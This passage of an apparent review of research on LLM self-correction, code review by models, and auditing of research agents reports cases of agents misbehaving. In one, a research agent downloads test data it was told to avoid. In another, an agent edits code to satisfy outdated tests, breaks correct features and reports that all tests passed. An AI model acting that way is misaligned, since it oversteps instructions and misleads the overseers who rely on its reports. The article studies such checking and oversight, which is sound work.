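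*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason not to use the confidence a model states in words to decide which of its answers to accept. Six models, five of them at or near the frontier in mid-2026, had to match three handwritten answers to the ages and genders of their writers. For five of the six, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88 per cent confidence and 23 per cent accuracy. After learning the true ages, it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, so a model can describe its error well and still judge badly. Three texts on one topic are narrow evidence, though, and Lee didn't ask the models to revise their answers.

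### Finding an error and fixing it

A revision can fail because the model doesn't detect the error, can't locate it, or can't correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested these abilities separately with DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model first attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and the tests then used the ones it got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
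|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

Claude corrected almost three times as many errors as it recognised. It probably solved those problems again from scratch when asked to verify them, without first identifying a mistake. Hints, which were the model's own guesses at the faulty step, made GPT-3.5 and Claude much less successful, perhaps because they concentrated on the wrong step. The paper concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek did slightly better with them.

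The experiment used the answer key to select only wrong answers for retesting, so it can't measure a break rate or a false-alarm rate. A model that called every solution wrong would get a perfect score for recognition. The correction rates also don't show whether revision would raise overall accuracy. DeepSeek corrected five errors without a hint, but its accuracy would have fallen if the same prompt had spoiled more than five of its 470 right answers.

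The paper has only weak evidence for its hypothesis that stronger models make deeper errors. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected 17 per cent of its errors, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for Claude. But DeepSeek had only 30 errors, so three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The evidence that its errors were deeper is even weaker. Each model classified its own errors as mistakes of calculation, logic or set-up, and nobody checked the labels. DeepSeek's shares for the three types, 44, 33 and 22 per cent, can't come from all 30 errors, though they would fit a sample of nine.

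Another, simpler explanation is that a more accurate model fails mainly on the hardest problems, which any model would find hard to correct. Comparing the models on problems that all of them missed would test this.

Newer results don't show a consistent relationship between a model's accuracy and its correction rate. In Stav and colleagues' experiments, Gemini Pro was far more accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5 and had the higher correction rate on three of the four tasks in the table above. On GSM8K, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters had an initial accuracy of about 80 per cent and corrected 48 per cent of its errors, while Llama-3.1-8B had an initial accuracy of 17 per cent and corrected 35 per cent. Different prompts and poor first answers complicate that comparison, but it doesn't support a general rule that better models correct a smaller share of their errors.

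### Missing facts

By rereading a draft, a model can notice that the abstract reports a 10 per cent fall in rice yields and the results section an 8 per cent fall, but it can't establish which figure the analysis produced. It also can't work out what a cited paper found if it never learned the finding and doesn't have the paper.

In the experiments on factual recall, rechecking also mostly did not improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 HotpotQA questions without access to Wikipedia. It answered 49 per cent correctly at first, 49 per cent after one round of self-correction and 43 per cent after two. Accuracy also dropped on the sports questions in Stav and colleagues' study.

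The trivia questions in *The Calibration Floor* are an exception. Counting only readable answers, the smaller Qwen model gained 3 points from revision and the larger one 0.7. Since the experiment supplied no facts, the models must have learned some answers that they failed to produce the first time. But the larger model changed 19 per cent of its readable answers and gained less than one point. If a research agent can open a source, that is a much better way to settle such a question than having the model answer again from memory.

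### Models trained to correct themselves

Most of these experiments used models with no special training in self-correction. Developers can train models to correct themselves through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. An early method, SCoRe, rewarded models over several attempts at the same problem. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* instead trains a model on single steps, first to prefer correct steps, then to flag and repair a faulty step before continuing. Across seven open models, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science problems rose by 0.5 to 5.2 points. For the model that improved most, most of the gain came from the first stage. The second stage, which teaches the correction itself, added 0.1 to 2.3 points across the models.

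*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to judge their own solutions also became better at producing them. How much a model benefits from training on its own revisions may depend on its size. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models trained on their own revised solutions to logic puzzles, and only the largest, with 12 billion parameters, came close to the results of training with the true answers.

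The newest evidence suggests that a model can get better at answering without getting better at deciding when to change its answer. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, recorded a model's answers to 327 questions and had 17 challengers dispute them, comprising 15 other models, an earlier copy of the model and the model's own critique. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53 per cent of the time when it was right and the challenger wrong, and 84 per cent of the time when the challenger was right and it was wrong. For Gemma-2 9B the figures were 25 and 93 per cent, so it usually gave way whether or not the challenger was right. Training for accuracy improved the first answers, as did SCoRe, but the models still gave up right answers about as often as before.

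Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models to challenge their own answers. The model answers a question and, in a separate context, writes the strongest case it can against its answer, even if the answer is right. It then judges that case and gives a final answer. The reward covers the first answer, the judgment and the final answer, with equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a correct challenge. When eleven frontier models challenged their answers, the trained models abandoned right answers less often than versions with ordinary training, by 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. Replacing the counterargument with one that had no content removed half to two thirds of the benefit, which suggests that the models had learned to weigh arguments and not just to keep their answers.

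This is the best evidence so far that training can lower the break rate without making a model refuse valid corrections. But it comes from two small models, and the method needs questions with known answers to calculate the reward.

### From short answers to research reports

Short-answer tests let researchers measure both rates on thousands of questions, which is very difficult with long reports. They also suggest which parts of a report a model could usefully recheck alone. The draft contains the information needed to check whether percentages add up, whether the abstract agrees with a table and whether a conclusion follows from its premises, much as a satisfiability puzzle contains what is needed to check a solution. Checking what a cited study found is more like answering the sports questions, because it requires information from outside the draft.

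These rates don't apply to reports, because a short answer is right or wrong, but a model revising a report can also soften a claim, delete it, or correct it in one paragraph and leave it unchanged in another. A second attempt can also fail in the same way as the first. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) recorded whether second attempts at an open-ended task fell into the same category of failure, and this measure would suit reports too.

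The test questions also contain all the information the model needs. A mathematics problem states all its quantities, so a careful enough model can find its mistake by working through the problem again. In the rice study, the evidence against the false claim is in the log, so even a model that solved every GSM8K problem would have no reason to change the draft without seeing the log.

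## Experiments with separate checkers: who checks and what they can see

A system can get around the limits of self-correction by passing the draft to a separate checker or by showing the checker material that the draft leaves out, such as the log in the rice study. Most experiments on separate checkers use code, because tests that the author never saw can show whether the code does what it was meant to do. Research agents also write code for their analyses, so these results apply more directly to that code than to the prose of their reports.

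### Telling right code from wrong

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review one another's code and their own. Each model first worked as a coding agent on requests that the researchers derived from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The researchers graded the results with hidden tests that the projects' developers had written for these changes. From each model's work they took 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same model. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Reviewers could write and run tests, and they could accept, reject or abstain. Nothing in the files identified the author.

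The share of errors that a reviewer catches means little by itself, since a reviewer that rejects everything catches them all. A better measure is Youden's J, which the table lists as "separation". It is the percentage of wrong code rejected plus the percentage of correct code accepted, minus 100. A perfect reviewer scores 100, and one that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random scores 0.

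| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Separation | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 8 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 4 | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 4 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 3 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 1 | 8.6% |
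| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 1 | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 1 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −2 | 3.7% |

GLM-5.3-Flash scores below zero because reviews without a verdict count as neither acceptances nor rejections. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60 per cent of the wrong code, the most of any reviewer, but it also rejected 58 per cent of the correct code. GLM-5.3 accepted almost everything and was just as bad at telling correct code from wrong code.

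Comparing verdicts within each pair helps explain the strict reviewers' behaviour. The published rates imply that GPT-6 Astra gave the correct and the wrong implementation of a request the same verdict in 84 per cent of pairs, accepted only the correct one in 8.6 per cent, and accepted only the wrong one in 7.4 per cent. Its verdict therefore depended mostly on the request and hardly at all on which implementation it read. Opus 5.5 also gave both implementations the same verdict in most pairs, but when its two verdicts differed, it was right about five times as often as it was wrong.

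In ordinary use, most rejections by even the best of these reviewers would be false alarms. About 8.6 per cent of the agents' submissions failed, by missing part of the request or breaking something that had worked. Out of 1,000 submissions, Opus 5.5 would reject about 20 of the 86 wrong ones and 71 of the 914 correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would reject 585 submissions, and 9 per cent of those submissions would be wrong, about the same share as in a random sample. The real false-alarm rates may be lower, because every correct implementation in the experiment came from a request that the same model had failed in another attempt. Such requests are probably harder than average.

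Some of the "wrong" code may also have been acceptable. Cuadron and Gupta had models investigate all 4,787 failures from the agents' first attempts, and the models attributed 795 of them, about one-sixth, to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or contradicted it. If the same share of the "wrong" implementations in the review experiment were acceptable, and Opus 5.5 accepted all of those, it would still have accepted 72 per cent of the rest.

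### Leniency towards a model's own code

Opus 5.5 accepted 91 per cent of its own wrong code and 75 per cent of other models' wrong code. The difference was larger for the three GPT models, which each accepted between 68 and 82 per cent of their own wrong code and between 37 and 52 per cent of other models'. It was 5 points for Opus 5 and 4 points for GLM-5.3. Cuadron and Gupta found no difference distinguishable from chance for the remaining four models.

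The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code: 14 to 34 per cent, against 45 to 61 per cent of other authors' correct code. Acceptance of correct and incorrect code each rose by about 30 points when the code was their own, so the models' ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. A reviewer might favour its own code because it recognises the style, or because it interprets the request the same way when reviewing as it did when writing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the effect did not depend on the reviewers knowing who wrote the code.

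These results suggest using a different model as the reviewer, though the gain may be small, because most reviewers in the table were nearly as poor at judging other models' code as their own. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) also shows that, in a comparison of vendors, a model with a high threshold for flagging faults can appear unable to detect them. Dong tested CrossAudit, a program in which a model from one company audits work by another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and the auditors read 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, along with 150 correct ones. Each auditor read every function eight times, and a function counted as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

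OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 30.0 per cent of the defective functions and 16.0 per cent of the correct ones. A stronger model from Anthropic, Haiku's own developer, flagged 3.6 and 3.3 per cent, barely distinguishing the two. It had objected to many more functions but graded those objections as advisory. When Dong counted every objection, the Anthropic model flagged 59.1 per cent of the defective functions and 34.0 per cent of the correct ones, a gap of 25 points, compared with 15 for Terra. Counting every objection was exploratory, and the two models ran with different sampling settings, so this is not a fair ranking of them. It does show that which of two reviewers appears better can depend on how severe an objection must be to block a function.

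On scientific code, Haiku was a worse reviewer of its own work than Terra was under the ordinary blocking rule. In the version of the experiment that stated the task most clearly, Haiku's separation was 8 points and Terra's was 37. Self-preference may not explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in more than authorship.

### Errors that repeated reading misses

Dong's repeated readings can be used to measure correlated misses. A single reading by Terra flagged 10.7 per cent of the defective functions on average. If every reading had the same independent chance of flagging each function, eight readings would together flag about 60 per cent, but they flagged only 30 per cent. The later readings mostly flagged functions that earlier readings had already flagged, and all eight missed many other defects.

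A panel that included models from other families found more defects but raised more false alarms. Twenty readings by three families together flagged 48.2 per cent of the defective functions and 36.0 per cent of the correct ones. That 12-point gap is smaller than the 14-point gap for Terra's eight readings alone. When any one objection blocks the work, a larger panel can behave like a single stricter reviewer. A majority vote would raise fewer false alarms but miss most of the defects.

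Forty readings by models from six families failed to flag 32 of the 110 defective functions, possibly because the specification didn't define what those functions should do. Dong had two models examine the 57 functions that the first three families missed, and they agreed that in 44 cases the specification did not determine the answer that the hidden test required. A reviewer with the specification and the code can't find such a fault by reading more carefully, whichever company trained it, and needs to ask whoever wrote the request.

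That explanation rests partly on self-assessment, because one of the two raters was the AI agent that had run the study. The raters also applied the label "not settled by the specification" after the results were known, reversing an earlier classification of the same functions, and the label excuses the auditors that the study was testing. A further rater agreed with its own earlier answers on only 7 of 11 repeated items. Another research group's work gives the labels some support, as it had independently listed 12 tasks in one of the test collections as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of these were among the defective cases, and the raters called nine of those eleven unsettled. But at least one reading had flagged 43 of the 68 functions that both raters called unsettled in the full set, so an unclear specification doesn't always prevent a fault from being found. People who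 had no part in the study should relabel the missed cases before anyone relies on the 44.

Different coding agents also tend to fail on the same requests. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, each agent carried out 20 requests in a row on the same project. When two different models both failed in a sequence, their first failure fell on the same request 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 5.4 per cent expected if their failures were unrelated. These errors occurred in writing code, not reviewing it, and difficult or badly worded requests probably explain many of them. Still, a designer who asks a second model to check the first can't assume that the two will fail on different tasks.

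### Showing the checker the research trace

Changing the evidence a reviewer sees can have a much larger effect than changing the reviewer. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves a checkpoint for every search, analysis and version of its code. They tested whether an auditor could use these records to find false claims. They took 50 claims the agent had reported in a project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims, and did the same with claims from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent.

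The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of altered claims the auditor found with the share of the claims it flagged that were in fact altered. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 as the auditor when it had access to DiscoveryAgent's records. When it saw only the report, its score fell to 0.268, which corresponds to finding about four of the 25 altered claims. An auditor that called every claim false would have scored 0.67, so the report-only auditors must have raised few objections. Scores without records were similarly low for Kosmos (0.135) and the coding agent (0.315).

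Auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and the coding agent than with DiscoveryAgent's, although the necessary evidence was usually there. One altered report gave the share of stars with data in a particular colour band as 58.7 per cent instead of 44.3. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found referred them to another file for the true figure. In the coding agent's report, Queen and colleagues had removed a warning that the agent used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, because the evidence for it was scattered across separate experiments. Designers therefore have to keep a log and organise it so that a checker can get from a claim to the right entry.

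Queen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure something narrower than scientific correctness. They altered the claims after the research had finished, so the records still contained the true values and every error was a mismatch between report and record. If the agent had mislabelled the stars at the start, the report and the records would have agreed, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

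The researchers also inserted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations and gave eight human reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code. They reported 21 problems, of which 1 matched an inserted error, an average of 0.25 per reviewer. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. They reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched an inserted error, an average of 3.50 per reviewer. The difference is large, but four people per group is a very small sample. The second group also received two kinds of help at once, so the study can't show whether reviewers would have done as well with the checkpoints alone, or how much of the work the agent did.

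The audit agents also found errors that nobody had planted. One traced some saved predictions back to a download of the test data, which the research agent had been told to avoid. The researchers restored the checkpoint from before the download, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. Another audit found that the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so that all genes beginning with "CD" counted as related. This undermined the conclusion of one round. The auditors found these faults, which were not mismatches between report and record, because the log showed how the agent had reached its results.

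### Errors that agree with the record

Dong studied errors in reported results, using items that each consisted of a report, a results file and a log of the run. A simple program checked whether every number in the report could be traced to its source. It flagged all 49 items in which the three documents disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three gave the same wrong value. A model auditor flagged 23 of these 25 and gave a sound reason for 21, although Dong judged the reasons only after the study.

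Rules and models also found different faults in datasets. A checking program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items. The model flagged 65, including 20 that the program had missed, which brought the combined total to 112. The model also flagged 2.9 per cent of the clean items. Dong read the flags on supposedly clean items in these two studies and found that some identified real faults the experimenter had introduced by accident. A false-alarm rate can therefore overstate a checker's mistakes when items labelled clean are faulty.

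A combination of the two kinds of check would suit the rice study. A tracing program would catch the missing regions but not mislabelled farm records. A model might flag the figures as implausible if it had a rough estimate of how much rice those regions produce.

How the prompt describes the task also affects what a checker can find. For scientific code, Dong used problems that researchers had divided into steps and asked Terra to audit one step at a time. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, eight readings flagged 87.7 per cent of the defective steps but also 68.7 per cent of the correct ones. Some objections were that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. A revised prompt identified the step as the thing to judge and the rest as background. The share of correct steps flagged then fell to 36.0 per cent and the share of defective steps flagged to 72.8 per cent, so the gap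 between the two rates almost doubled, from 19 to 37 percentage points.

With the revised prompt, a single reading flagged on average 61.7 per cent of defective steps and 19.8 per cent of correct ones, a difference of about 42 percentage points. The other seven readings added more false alarms than correct detections. An outside audit found contradictory instructions and unreproducible answers in this set of problems, so some steps labelled defective may be correct, and the exact rates are uncertain.

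A designer also needs proof that the checker received all the material. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) gave a simulated reviewer four truncated versions of a text, ranging from 1 per cent of it to all but the last character, and had it report no problems each time. An earlier version of their software recorded all four as completed reviews. Unless a system logs how much text it delivered, "no problems found" can come from a reviewer that received almost nothing.

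### Checking claims against the wider literature

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked how well specialists can judge a report's claims against the wider literature, not only against the sources the report cites. They recruited doctoral-level researchers with publications in the relevant fields, and used AI systems to write reports on questions these experts proposed. The experts then judged 40 claims per report. A quarter of all the items they judged were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences altered to contain an error, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

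The experts judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden test claims correctly, even though they were working in their own fields and knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. Four out of five of these claims were unsupported, so marking every one as unsupported would have scored 80 per cent. The experts must have missed between a quarter and a half of the inserted errors, depending on how well they did on the supported claims. Human labels may therefore be a poor answer key for long research reports, and a disagreement between a model and an expert doesn't show which of them is wrong.

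The experts did much better when they reviewed an agent's objections instead. In later rounds, a verification agent judged the same claims, and wherever it disagreed with the current label, it submitted its verdict and evidence. The expert then decided whether the verdict or the label was better supported. After four rounds, with a stronger agent each time, the labels were right on 90.9 per cent of the hidden tests. This fits the results with audit agents, where a person could also examine a specific objection and its evidence without searching a long report unaided. But the experts also returned to the same claims several times, and the study had no group that took a second look without an agent, so part of the gain could come from the extra time.

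The group's own verification agent reads the entire report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks detailed questions about each one before it gives a verdict. On the resulting benchmark, its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than that of SAFE, an earlier fact-checker that matches claims to short passages from search results, and 14.3 points higher than that of GPT Researcher, a general research agent that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues adapted for checking. Reading more of each document plausibly explains some of this advantage. However, verification agents also helped to revise the labels used to score them, so an error that the agents share and the experts accept would be scored as correct. The hidden tests are better evidence because their answers didn't change.

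### When running code is an independent check

A reviewer can still miss errors when it runs the code as well as reading it. The reviewer wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94 to 98 per cent of Cuadron and Gupta's reviews. Counting only those reviews changed none of the error rates by more than two percentage points.

A benchmark of code review seems to suggest the opposite. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments for 71.9 per cent of the changes, although it ran code in only 9.7 per cent of its turns. GPT-5.6 Sol ran code in 6.9 per cent of its turns. Both spent most of their turns reading and searching.

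The same Opus 5 accepted 89 per cent of wrong implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, but the two figures measure different abilities. In the benchmark, a reviewer makes several comments and succeeds if one of them names the known bug, even if the rest are mistaken. In the experiment, the reviewer has to decide whether any of its suspicions is serious enough to reject the work. The bugs differ as well. In the benchmark, Opus 5 caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the change was merged, and 64.2 per cent of those that people discovered only later. In the experiment, the agents that wrote the wrong implementations had almost always tested their code before submitting it, so the easiest errors were probably gone.

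Missing context caused many of the benchmark's failures. Performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent on code from a large company's private projects, where reviewers more often needed information about other parts of the software. Comments in the code or descriptions of the change also misled some reviewers. Prompts that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8 per cent and increased the cost by a tenth. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7 per cent, at more than five times the cost.

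Tests did not help in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment because the reviewers had to work out the expected results themselves. If a reviewer misreads the request in the same way as the code's author, the wrong code passes the test. The reviewers' tests passed the correct implementation and failed the wrong one in only 2 to 13 per cent of pairs. The code authors' own tests were no better. Agents ran tests before 97 per cent of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent overall.

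A checker that invents expectations about what code should do can also reject correct code. When four models wrote tests from the request alone, the human developers' correct solution passed only 30 to 56 per cent of the time.

One of Cuadron and Gupta's cases shows how an agent's misunderstanding can affect what it tests. GPT-5.6 had added three functions to a program for building command-line tools, and two of them could each register a command alone. In a fresh conversation, the agent was then asked to make the three work in combination. It saw in the project's history that the functions were new and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them, tested the combined form and submitted the work after all 41 relevant tests passed. The two functions no longer worked alone. None of the visible tests covered that use, and the agent didn't write one because it believed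 that use didn't matter.

A test written by someone else can also mislead if it is out of date. In another project, Claude Fable 5 found two old tests failing on a part of the program that it had no instructions to change. The tests required a colon that had been deliberately removed to meet an earlier request. The agent put the colon back, which broke two features that had been correct, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

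Running code is therefore an independent check only when the expected result comes from outside the author's reading of the task and still applies. In the rice study, a test that checks only whether the script finishes and finds a negative effect of warm nights would pass whether the script used one region or five. Rerunning the script would reproduce the reported number, which confirms that the report matches the code, but the code could still depart from the plan. A check that counts the regions in the output and compares the total with the five the agronomist requested would fail. So would a test on artificial data in which each region has a different, known effect. Whoever sets these expectations doesn't need to be an expert in the code but does need to know what the study was supposed to do.

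### What an outside verdict is worth

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a reliable verdict helps. When an agent submitted work that failed the hidden tests, it received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair the work. Five models repaired between 29 and 45 per cent of their failures. Two of them were also tested with a message that named the failing tests, and their repair rates rose from about 30 to about 46 per cent. Repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised the rates to 54 and 59 per cent, with little gain after the fourth.

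These correction rates are for a checker that detects every failure. A model reviewer's would be much lower. Opus 5.5 rejected 23 per cent of wrong code, so if the code it rejected were repaired at the same rate of 29 to 45 per cent, the correction rate would be only 7 to 10 per cent.

To measure the damage from false alarms, the researchers also sent the failure message after randomly chosen correct submissions. Agents usually changed something in response but broke the work in only 1.4 to 1.7 per cent of cases. This damage still accumulates over a long project. GPT-5.6 completed all 20 requests in 44 of 100 projects with no verdicts and in 60 with accurate verdicts. The number fell to 58 when the checker also rejected one in ten correct submissions, and to 47 when it rejected half of them. At the higher rate, each correct submission has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being broken, or roughly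 13 per cent over 20 requests, which almost cancels the benefit of the verdicts.

These false alarms were bare messages that gave the agents no wrong advice to follow, so a critic that explains its objection might do more harm. In a further test, each repair began in a fresh conversation, without the discussion in which the agent had written the code. The share of projects that ended in working order still rose for all ten models, by 1 to 22 percentage points, but the share in which the agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

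## Experiments on critique loops in agents that write research reports

Researchers score a report before and after revision and count what it gained and lost, because long reports have no equivalent of the hidden tests that can show whether code works. In these experiments, agents made most of the requested changes but damaged other parts of the report. Checking worked better for agents that search the web for one short answer.

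### How researchers score a revision

Most benchmarks for report-writing agents use a rubric, a list of things that a good report should contain. A rubric for the rice question might require the report to give the size of the yield loss and separate night from day temperatures. A model reads the report and marks each criterion. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. The coverage score is the average mark, weighted by the importance of each criterion. Some rubrics also list errors that lower the score if the report contains them.

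A report can cover every criterion without good sources, so Chen and colleagues also split it into single claims. A model compares each claim with the pages it cites, which gives two ratios:

citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

First drafts by OpenAI's research agent made 64 claims on average. About 29 had a citation, and the cited pages supported about 21. That is about 70 per cent of the cited claims (faithfulness) and about a third of all claims (groundedness). Neither ratio measures how many claims are true, because some sources are wrong and a claim can be true without a citation. *CompareDR* (2026), a protocol for scoring reports, therefore judges each citation first and checks the fact separately against other evidence.

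To measure damage, Chen and colleagues calculate what share of the rubric criteria at least partly covered by the earlier version score lower after revision. They call this the break rate, and it counts criteria rather than individual claims.

### Edits that damage the rest of the report

Chen and colleagues tested five agents on 266 research questions from three collections. Each agent wrote a report and revised it after one of three kinds of request. The general request was only "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." For a content request, a model playing the user asked for one point that the rubric required and the report lacked. A format request was for a change such as adding a glossary or varying the sentences, which shouldn't affect what the report covers.

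| Agent | Break rate, general request | Break rate, content request | Break rate, format request | Supported claims per report, before and after general request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 15% | 30% | 15% | 21 → 16 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 21% | 34% | 28% | 96 → 9 |
| LangChain (GPT-4.1-mini) | 9% | 39% | 24% | 27 → 29 |
| Tongyi | 10% | 32% | 23% | not trained to cite |
| DR Tulu | 11% | 24% | 14% | 43 → 41 |

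The average break rate was 13 per cent after a general request, 31 per cent after a content request and 21 per cent after a format request. In nearly every case, the agents carried out the requests more than 90 per cent of the time. But after content requests, every agent except DR Tulu lost coverage on all three collections, by up to 11.5 points.

Part of that loss comes from the design of the experiment. If a report covers 15 criteria, asking for one missing point directly adds one more criterion, while a break rate of 31 per cent lowers the marks on four or five of those 15. When Chen and colleagues put several requests into one message, coverage rose and the break rate fell.

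An agent asked to change the style of a text can also remove content. In one format request, a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The agent rewrote the company history in shorter sentences and dropped the paragraph on the company going public, including the point that its early revenue came mainly from government contracts. It also added details about the kinds of records Palantir's software linked that were not in the original passage.

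Citations also got worse. After the general request, 68 per cent of the reports by Perplexity's agent had none. The reports still made about 123 claims on average, down from 153, but the cited sources supported only 9 of them. Many of the others may have been as true as before, but readers could no longer trace them. LangChain's agent was the only one whose coverage clearly improved after a general request, by 3.6 points. It added about 11 claims per report, but the number of supported claims rose by fewer than two, so its reports were more complete but less well sourced.

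More rounds of revision didn't solve the problem. On a subset of 75 questions, the agents received up to three content requests, one after another. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90 per cent of the requests in the first revision, but after the last revision its reports satisfied only 66 per cent of all the requests made up to that point. Citation faithfulness and groundedness fell over the rounds for every agent that cites sources.

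Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. One turned the user's feedback into a list of specific edits, and the other gave the revision to a separate model with a search tool. The separate model cut the break rate of OpenAI's agent after content requests from 30 to 11 per cent, and coverage rose by 5 points instead of falling by 4. However, citation faithfulness fell by 30 points, compared with 22 without the remedy. Better instructions about citing might help. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports that two simple changes to AI-Q, a report-writing system, raised citation recall by 5 per cent and precision by 3 to 7 per cent. One of the changes was guidance on citations.

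GPT-4.1-mini did all the scoring in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Two of the researchers checked its marks, from before and after revision, on 30 criteria it had scored as broken, and agreed with 96 per cent of them. The reported breaks therefore seem real, but the researchers did not check criteria scored as preserved, so their check doesn't measure how many breaks the model missed. The source checks are less certain, because the model judged summaries of the cited pages, and a summary can omit the sentence that supports a claim.

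The agents also ran on models that are now old or small. OpenAI's stronger o3 agent had a break rate of 19 per cent after content requests, but the test covered only ten questions.

### What an outside diagnosis adds

The agents could search the web for new evidence while revising, so the general request doesn't test intrinsic self-correction. But they weren't told what to look for. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents are told this.

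They ran three models in LangChain's framework on 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark with rubrics written by experts. More than half of the rubrics' 1,998 criteria concerned factual accuracy, and the rest covered depth of analysis, presentation and citations. GPT-5.2 marked each criterion as met or unmet.

The agent produced two separate revisions of each first draft, one after a general request to reflect and the other after a diagnosis of its research. GPT-4.1 wrote the diagnosis by looking for patterns in which criteria the report had met and failed, then describing two or three weaknesses. For example, if a report mentioned a law but none of its provisions, the diagnosis might suggest reading the text of the law. The agent still had to find the missing facts. The researchers then diagnosed the revised report and had the agent revise it again.

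| Model | Revision | Criteria gained | Criteria lost | Change in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | General request | 174 | 112 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | First diagnosis | 393 | 126 | +15.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Second diagnosis | 237 | 211 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | General request | 158 | 145 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | First diagnosis | 374 | 166 | +11.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Second diagnosis | 219 | 281 | −5.0 |
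| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General request | 199 | 198 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | First diagnosis | 301 | 166 | +8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Second diagnosis | 197 | 123 | +4.0 |

The diagnosis helped mainly by increasing the number of criteria gained. With it, both GPT models gained more than twice as many criteria as after the general request and lost slightly more. Factual accuracy followed the overall pattern. DeepSeek's revision gained 105 factual criteria and lost 123 after the general request, but gained 163 and lost 87 after the diagnosis.

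After the first diagnosis, the agents met 35 to 40 per cent of the criteria they had previously failed. This is not comparable with the figure of over 90 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study, which counts only the points mentioned in the feedback. The gains also overstate what a critic could achieve in ordinary use, because the diagnosis came from the same rubric that graded the revision. The result shows that agents can act on a good diagnosis, but not that a critic could write one without the rubric.

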